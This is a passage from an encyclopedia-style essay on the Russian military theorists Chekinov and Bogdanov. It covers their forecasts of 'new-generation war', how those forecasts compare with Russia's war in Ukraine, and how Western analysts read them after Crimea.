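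Other Russians did take up these questions, and FPRI's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022) covers their debates on autonomous weapons and the ethics of "killer robots". The prediction itself fit official ambitions. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* finds that the Russian military wants unmanned systems to replace soldiers, not just support them. It adds that Russian leaders might endorse fully autonomous systems if these become feasible.

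### The revisions of 2015 and 2017

In October 2015 the two men published a second forecast, which kept most of the sequence. War would still begin with electronic attack and an aerospace operation, now including space-based weapons. They expected nuclear weapons to become less significant because precise conventional weapons could now achieve strategic and political objectives. In 2013 they had advised Russia to deter an attacker with measures that included warning of immediate nuclear retaliation. That advice is compatible with the later forecast, since nuclear weapons can still deter wars even if they matter less for winning them.

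Chekinov and Bogdanov also estimated the length of the opening period, but Thomas reports their estimate in two ways. In the 2019 study of Russian forecasts, Thomas gives it as "at least a month" against a competent enemy, which leaves room for a much longer war. In 2020, Thomas gives it as approximately a month, depending on specific factors. In both versions, the closing period was to be as short as possible.

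The January 2017 article does not mention new-generation war, but Thomas counted twelve mentions of "new-type war". The article lists seven categories of war (traditional, noncontact, information, network-centric, hybrid, cold and environmental), but only traditional war and cold war get much space. New-type war comes under cold war. Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote that the West had begun it against Russia after the Second World War and was still waging it, through political pressure, information sabotage, secret services and devious diplomacy. Its victims may not recognise it as war because it looks peaceful, but the two men considered it more efficient than traditional war.

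In the same article they held that the main content of war was still armed force, which is hard to reconcile with including cold war in the list. In 2013 Chekinov and Bogdanov had quoted Makhmut Gareyev, then president of the Academy of Military Sciences, who defined war as armed violence and called any confrontation without it merely struggle. By 2017 they seemed to want to keep Gareyev's definition and also call the nonmilitary struggle a war. Thomas (2019), in *Russian Military Thought*, describes a long debate on the same problem that year among Russian military specialists, who disagreed over whether cyber and other nonmilitary means had changed the character of war.

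Thomas was surprised that Chekinov and Bogdanov dropped the term "new-generation war", given how much attention the 2013 article had received in the West. He noted that the term had also nearly disappeared from the Russian armed forces. He tentatively suggests that the two men and others were following Gerasimov, who had brought up new-type war in 2013.

This is plausible, but the timing doesn't fit well. Gerasimov used the phrase "new-type conflicts" for the Arab Spring in the same February article that they quoted and footnoted in 2013. They had therefore seen the phrase before they published their forecast, but they still used the term "new-generation war". The change was also gradual. They were already writing of a "new-type of warfare" in October 2015, and in November 2016 they described wars of "controlled chaos" as a new type.

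They had probably changed the subject as well as the label. They used "new-generation war" for a high-technology assault that Russia might face one day, and "new-type war" for pressure that they believed Russia was already under. That pressure would have seemed more urgent after Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea and eastern Ukraine in 2014. The older idea partly survived, since the "noncontact war" on the 2017 list is Slipchenko's term for much the same thing.

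### The forecast and the war in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, just over eight years after the forecast appeared. The early stages partly matched it. Russia spent months massing troops and making diplomatic demands while its officials denied any plan to attack, and many of its own soldiers did not know what was coming. But the United States publicised the preparations, and Ukraine's government and army did not collapse. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foreword—How to Evaluate the Modernized Russian Military’s Performance in Ukraine* suggests that Moscow may have expected Ukrainian forces to be closer in quality and resolve to those of 2014. Moscow also failed to foresee that President Volodymyr Zelensky would stay and fight.

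Russia also began the war with the electronic attack that Chekinov and Bogdanov had forecast. About an hour before the invasion, hackers disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, and in the first days Russian jamming disrupted Ukraine's air defence radars. The jamming also disrupted Russian communications, and the Russians soon had to reduce it. Electronic warfare then became constant along the whole front. Each side jammed the other's drones and changed frequencies to avoid being jammed, and from 2024 both increasingly used drones that trail an optical fibre, which jamming cannot affect. Chekinov and Bogdanov were right that electronic warfare would be important, but they expected it mainly to cripple the enemy at the start of a war.

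Russia fired more than 100 missiles on the first day of the invasion without destroying Ukraine's air defences or its leadership. The forecast places systematic strikes on the power grid on day one, but Russia began them only in October 2022. The order of events also differed from the forecast. Russian ground troops crossed the border within hours of the first strikes, and airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport near Kyiv the same morning. From then on ground forces did most of the fighting, rather than just clearing up what the missiles had left.

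The hope of a quick decision, which was not confined to theorists, also failed. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) had judged that Russia had almost finished turning an army designed for long, large-scale war into a compact one for swift, intense operations. In the Leiden dissertation *The Continuity and Discontinuity of Fundamental Military Concepts in Russian Military Thought* (2023), Yüksel, a former NATO intelligence officer, describes how Russia attacked with standing forces and no wartime mobilisation, aiming to envelop the Ukrainians rapidly from north and south. Russia suffered heavy losses, and the war became one of attrition. In September 2022 Russia called up 300,000 reservists.

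The 2015 estimate of about a month fits the opening campaign fairly well, since Russia gave up its attack on Kyiv after five to six weeks. The short closing period that Chekinov and Bogdanov forecast never came. In 2025 the war was in its fourth year, with a front of about 1,000 kilometres and armies that together numbered more than a million. The two men had thought mass armies and continuous front lines were a thing of the past.

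Drones were one reason for this. By 2025 small drones, many costing a few hundred dollars, were causing most of the casualties on both sides. Together with satellites, they let crews find and strike a target within minutes, much as Chekinov and Bogdanov had forecast. But the two men had expected this technology to favour an attacker with overwhelming superiority. In Ukraine both sides had the technology, and it made movement near the front so dangerous that neither could easily mass troops for a breakthrough.

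The passage on robots has held up better than most of the article. Flying robots came first, in enormous numbers. Wheeled and tracked ones followed, and by 2025 they were carrying supplies, evacuating the wounded, laying and clearing mines and sometimes attacking. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade assaulted Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and drones and no infantry. Walking robots were rare, and no leaping ones were seen in use. Human operators still controlled most machines in 2025, although some drones could steer themselves over the last stretch to a target the operator had chosen.

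Chekinov and Bogdanov had, however, made success depend on superiority in information and technology, and Russia did not have enough of either against Ukraine, which had Western intelligence and weapons. Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 followed their sequence much more closely than Russia's war in Ukraine did. Israeli agents launched drones from inside Iran, the first strikes killed senior commanders and crippled air defences, and the fighting ended after twelve days without a ground invasion. But Iran's government survived, and Iran, like Iraq in 1991, was much weaker in the air than its attacker.

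Yüksel concludes that the war has apparently confirmed that military means are decisive in Russian strategic thinking, and that it refutes the Western argument that Russia had put nonmilitary means ahead of force. He finished his research before the invasion and wrote this in a preface that covers the war only to mid-2022, but later events have not weakened his conclusions. Russia took Crimea in 2014 in less than a week and with little violence, but in the Donbas it spent eight years backing separatists, mostly covertly, before it invaded openly to get what it wanted. The Donbas case supports what Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote in 2017 about armed force remaining the main content of war, but it counts against their claim that new-type war is the more efficient kind.

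## Their standing in Russia and their reception abroad

Bogdanov and Chekinov wrote regularly for their profession's leading journal, but there is little evidence that they changed Russian doctrine. They became much better known abroad, largely because their forecast of new-generation war came out about four months before Russia seized Crimea in February 2014.

### Influence in Russia

For almost seven years, *Military Thought* published a joint article by Bogdanov and Chekinov about every six months. Its editors evidently valued their work, but that doesn't show that other officers used it, and some of the articles repeat earlier ones. Citation counts from the Russian Science Citation Index, a national database, would be a better measure of their influence. Thomas gives none, and his claims about their impact concern Western readers.

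Some of their vocabulary appears in official documents. Russia's military doctrine of December 2014 lists indirect and asymmetric methods among the features of modern conflict, and the two men had published articles on both by 2011. But Putin had promised asymmetric responses in 2006, and Gerasimov wrote in February 2013 that asymmetric actions had come into wide use. The drafters could have taken the idea from either Putin or Gerasimov.

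The same problem affects the article Bogdanov wrote with V. N. Gorbunov in 2009. It divides conflicts into armed conflicts, local wars, regional wars and large-scale wars, a division Yüksel calls the most widely known Russian classification. Russia's doctrine of 2000 already used those categories, so Bogdanov was explaining existing official policy.

Russian generals did not take up the term "new-generation war". According to *The Evolving Nature of Russia's Way of War* (2019), a reprint of a 2017 article by Thomas, "new-generation warfare" had not appeared in Russian military publications since 2013. In *The Evolution of Russian Military Thought*, Thomas (2016) traced the General Staff's interest in a different concept, "new-type warfare". Lieutenant General Andrey Kartapolov, then head of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate, explained this concept in an article in early 2015.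 In March 2019, Gerasimov spoke of preparing the armed forces for wars of a new type.

Gerasimov's influence on them is easier to show than theirs on him. At the start of their 2013 article, Chekinov and Bogdanov quoted a passage in which he wrote that attacking from a distance was becoming the main way to achieve the goals of an operation, and that the differences between strategic, operational and tactical actions, and between offence and defence, were levelling off. They repeated both predictions more strongly in January 2015. Much of the 2013 article's opening summarises recent Russian commentary. Five of the pieces it cites had appeared in Moscow weeklies between late February and mid-April of that year, including one by Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for the defence industry.

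Bogdanov and Chekinov may have contributed to the thinking behind Gerasimov's article. They were writing about asymmetric and indirect actions before Gerasimov became Chief of the General Staff in November 2012, and Bogdanov had headed its research centre. In *Russia's Armed Forces Under Gerasimov, the Man Without a Doctrine*, Riddle describes Gerasimov as more a representative of Russian military officialdom than the source of its main ideas. If so, all three men may have drawn on the same staff work, and outsiders can't tell who had which idea first.

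### Beside other Russian theorists

Yüksel divides the Russian military thinkers of 1990–2010 into traditionalists and modernists. The traditionalists, led by Gareyev and the defence minister Sergei Ivanov, wanted to meet new problems with inherited concepts and kept violence at the centre of their understanding of war. They were mostly senior officers, which gave them an advantage inside the high command, and they defended their position partly by pointing to Russia's technological inferiority. Vorobyov and Kiselev led the modernists, who wanted a new theory of war that accounted for precision weapons, robotics and artificial intelligence. They also thought Russians should study American strategy more closely.

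Chekinov and Bogdanov belonged partly to both camps. Yüksel discusses an earlier article by Bogdanov, *Warfare of the Future*, alongside the modernists' ideas because Bogdanov predicted that wars would open with air and space operations using precision weapons. But the two men also relied on Gareyev's definition of war and kept the Soviet concept of the initial period of war. Yüksel finds that Russian theorists tended to fit American ideas into existing Russian concepts. In their 2013 article, for example, Chekinov and Bogdanov took "network-centric warfare", an American concept for linking sensors, commanders and weapons through a shared network, and placed it in a war that the opening period decides.

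Gareyev had far more institutional weight than Bogdanov or Chekinov. He had been a deputy chief of the General Staff, and he presided over the Academy of Military Sciences from its founding in 1995 until his death in 2019. The chief of the General Staff gives an annual speech there. Slipchenko was more original, since Bogdanov and Chekinov borrowed the idea of war without contact from him. Thomas compares Bogdanov and Chekinov with Kiselev and Vorobyov, whose discussions were equally rich but mostly about tactics, and considers the first pair unusual for covering the whole of strategy. That breadth doesn't show that they had more influence, and of all these writers only Gerasimov had the authority to order that an idea be put into practice.

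### The Western reading after Crimea

Russian troops without insignia took control of Crimea within weeks, and Western analysts searched recent Russian writing for an explanation. Many treated Gerasimov's 2013 article as a blueprint for the operation. They called it the "Gerasimov Doctrine", a name the British analyst Mark Galeotti had coined on his blog, but Riddle points out that no such doctrine exists.

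In *Russia's New Generation Warfare in Ukraine*, a paper for the National Defence Academy of Latvia, Bērziņš (2014) described the Crimean campaign as new-generation warfare put fully into practice. By his count, fewer than 10,000 Russian assault troops had faced 16,000 Ukrainian military personnel, and all 190 Ukrainian bases had surrendered within three weeks. He condensed Chekinov and Bogdanov's article on new-generation war into eight phases, which start with nonmilitary pressure, deception, bribery and propaganda and end with missile strikes and the destruction of any remaining resistance.

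Bērziņš took most of his wording straight from the article but changed the meaning in important ways. Chekinov and Bogdanov expected "international bands of militants" to arrive in the target country, which Bērziņš changed to "Russian bands of militants". In the original, the sentence follows one about stirring up Islamist radicals, so they were probably thinking of foreign fighters in countries like Libya and Syria. Bērziņš also assumed that Russia would begin each phase only after the earlier ones had succeeded. Chekinov and Bogdanov did not number any phases and expected many of the measures to overlap.

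The first four phases resemble what happened in Crimea fairly well, but the missile strikes and the aerospace operation, which are central to the forecast, have no counterpart there. The article also appeared only four months before the operation, which is very little time for two officers outside active service to influence a military plan. It is more likely that the planners were familiar with the same ideas as Chekinov and Bogdanov than that they took them from the article.

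Bērziņš also listed ten guidelines for developing Russian forces by 2020, including a move to "a state of permanent war". From this he inferred that Russia had a permanent enemy in Western civilisation. His footnote shows that he adapted the list, which looks like a summary of Russian policy, from a lecture Peter Mattsson gave in Riga on 19 February 2014. The idea of permanent war is not in the 2013 article, which recommends peace treaties and confidence-building to prevent war.

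This interpretation spread beyond Latvia. The journal *Military Operations* republished Bērziņš's paper in autumn 2014, and Aspen Institute Central Europe's *The New Generation of Russian Warfare* repeats the phases and the passage on the permanent enemy. Bērziņš warned that Latvia was already facing the first two phases and questioned whether NATO's promise of collective defence would apply if Russia took the Estonian city of Narva without an open armed attack.

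Others used different names for what Russia was doing. NATO adopted "hybrid warfare", which the American Frank Hoffman had introduced in 2007 for wars that mix conventional weapons with irregular tactics, terrorism and crime. Oscar Jonsson and Robert Seely proposed "full-spectrum conflict" in 2015. In *The Theory and Practice of New Generation Warfare* (2020), Bērziņš objected that such labels force Russian thought into Western categories, and he kept the Russian term. He defined it as a changing combination of asymmetric warfare, low-intensity conflict, network-centric warfare, Slipchenko's sixth-generation warfare and reflexive control, which means feeding an opponent information that leads him to make the decision you want.

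Bērziņš had a good reason to start from Russian texts, but he sometimes treated the two men's views as Russia's. He listed ten instruments of asymmetric warfare that "the Russians" consider most important, and the first three closely match a list in Chekinov and Bogdanov's 2010 article. He also wrote that the concept of new-generation warfare does not presuppose armed force. That contradicts their 2013 article, in which the attacker's main objectives include defeating the enemy's main forces and overrunning its territory.

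Jonsson later argued in a book, partly from research in Moscow, that the Russian government and armed forces think the nature of war has changed. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Russian Understanding of War* summarises the argument, they believe information warfare can now achieve a war's political goals without military means. Chekinov and Bogdanov's views only partly fit this argument, because they expected information and psychological warfare to dominate but still thought ground forces necessary.

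The term "new generation warfare" was still in use in the West more than a decade after the article appeared. Belgium's Royal Higher Institute for Defence held a colloquium on Russia's use of it in March 2025, covering conventional fighting, sabotage, disinformation, political interference and economic pressure. Recorded Future's *Preparing for Russia's New Generation Warfare in Europe* (2026) refers to a Russian "New Generation Warfare doctrine" and warns of a coordinated hybrid campaign against NATO. No official Russian doctrine has that name, and much of what these Western analysts describe is closer to what the two men called "new-type war" in 2017.

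Sokov (2025), in *Russian Hybrid (New Generation) Warfare*, uses the term more narrowly, to mean the military operations that Russia would conduct as part of a wider struggle that also includes political, economic and informational measures. He complains that after 2014 Western writers applied "hybrid warfare" to nearly all of Russian foreign policy, until it no longer meant anything. His definition fits the 2013 article better than most, because the decisive blows the article forecasts are military.

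### Whose way of war?

Western readers disagree about whether Chekinov and Bogdanov were describing a Russian plan or a threat to Russia. Their "aggressor" is plainly modelled on the United States and its allies. He acts with the "purported aims of promoting democracy and respect for human rights", runs propaganda from an air base in Florida and uses network-centric warfare. Russia appears as a possible victim whose defence and economic potential "has waned significantly over the past two or three decades". Their advice near the end of the paper is mainly about deterrence. They say Russia should first try to improve relations and, if that fails, convince the aggressor that he would lose more from an attack than he could gain.

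The closing paragraphs also contain the best evidence for the other reading. There the two men wrote that Russia's forces "must be ready to fight new-generation wars in the medium and long terms" and should use indirect operations from a distance. A footnote to that sentence cites a 2010 article on "metaprogramming", the supposed form of mind control they had described in 2011, so they probably had psychological manipulation in mind as well as missiles. They named "anticipatory operations" as one of the main factors in success and ended by warning that a country with a defensive doctrine might fare badly in a surprise attack.

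Those sentences imply that Russia should not only improve its air defences but also learn the aggressor's methods and perhaps strike first. But the two men justified this as a way to avoid repeating a "historical mistake", which probably refers to the German surprise attack of 1941. They did not set out a campaign against a named country or mention Ukraine or Crimea. The article is best read as an assessment of a threat, followed by advice to acquire some of the same capabilities.

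Thomas combines the two readings. He considers the article evidence of Russian paranoia, since many of the weapons it mentions were in service in the United States but only under development in Russia. He also considers it evidence of a Russian plan to respond. He thinks its most important sentence is the prediction that a new-generation war will follow the "rules and customs" of the side best prepared to use new technology, and he therefore urges the West to consider what a war fought by Russia's rules would look like. But the next sentences in the article are about economically advanced countries trying to keep their technological lead, so the two men probably feared that the rules would be American.

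Bērziņš defends the plan reading differently. He accepts that Gerasimov was describing American methods in 2013, but he argues that Russian accounts of Western strategy often reveal Russia's own. His example is a list of nine ways the West might attack Russia, published by Aleksandr Nagornyi and Vladislav Shurygin in 2013. The list included support for armed separatists, demoralising the army and causing mass panic. Bērziņš thinks it strongly reflects what Russia later did in Ukraine.

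Armed forces do copy their opponents, and Sokov also concludes that Russia borrowed many of its hybrid methods from American practice in the Balkans, Iraq and Afghanistan. But the argument can be used to treat any Russian complaint about the West as an admission of what Russia itself does, so it needs independent evidence that Russia adopted the method in question. There is such evidence for backing armed separatists in the Donbas, but not for the genetically engineered mood-altering weapons that Chekinov and Bogdanov also attributed to the aggressor.

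### Journal articles as evidence of policy

An article in *Military Thought*, the Defence Ministry's journal, is good evidence of what worried experienced officers and which ideas the editors were willing to print. It can't show that the General Staff accepted the ideas, wrote them into a war plan or paid for the weapons. In 2016, Chekinov and Bogdanov themselves distinguished theorists' proposals from approved doctrine.

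Bērziņš suggests testing whether military science influences Russian policy by comparing the theory with official documents and with what Russian forces do in the field. Exercises are another useful check. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War* notes that Russian theorists never lost interest in large wars between states, and that Russia rehearses such wars in its annual strategic exercises. The exercises match the theory on this point, but that doesn't show whether the theorists persuaded the General Staff or simply shared its assumptions.

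Approved ideas can also fail for lack of means. Sokov contrasts the theoretical work of the early 2010s with Russia's later attempts to apply it, in Syria and elsewhere. Those operations had some success, but it never lasted, mainly because Russia lacked the necessary money and military capabilities.

Minic, in *How the Russian Army Changed its Concept of War, 1993-2022*, makes a stronger case for the influence of theory. He argues that the 2022 "special military operation" against Ukraine grew out of three decades of Russian theorising about how to bypass armed struggle, and that its planners did not expect the war that followed. If he is right, military theorists as a group may have encouraged the belief that Ukraine would fall quickly. It would still be hard to say how much blame belongs to Chekinov and Bogdanov, who were only two participants in a long debate. They predicted that an attacker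 would most likely send in ground troops only after destroying most of the defending units, whereas Russia sent them in on the first day.
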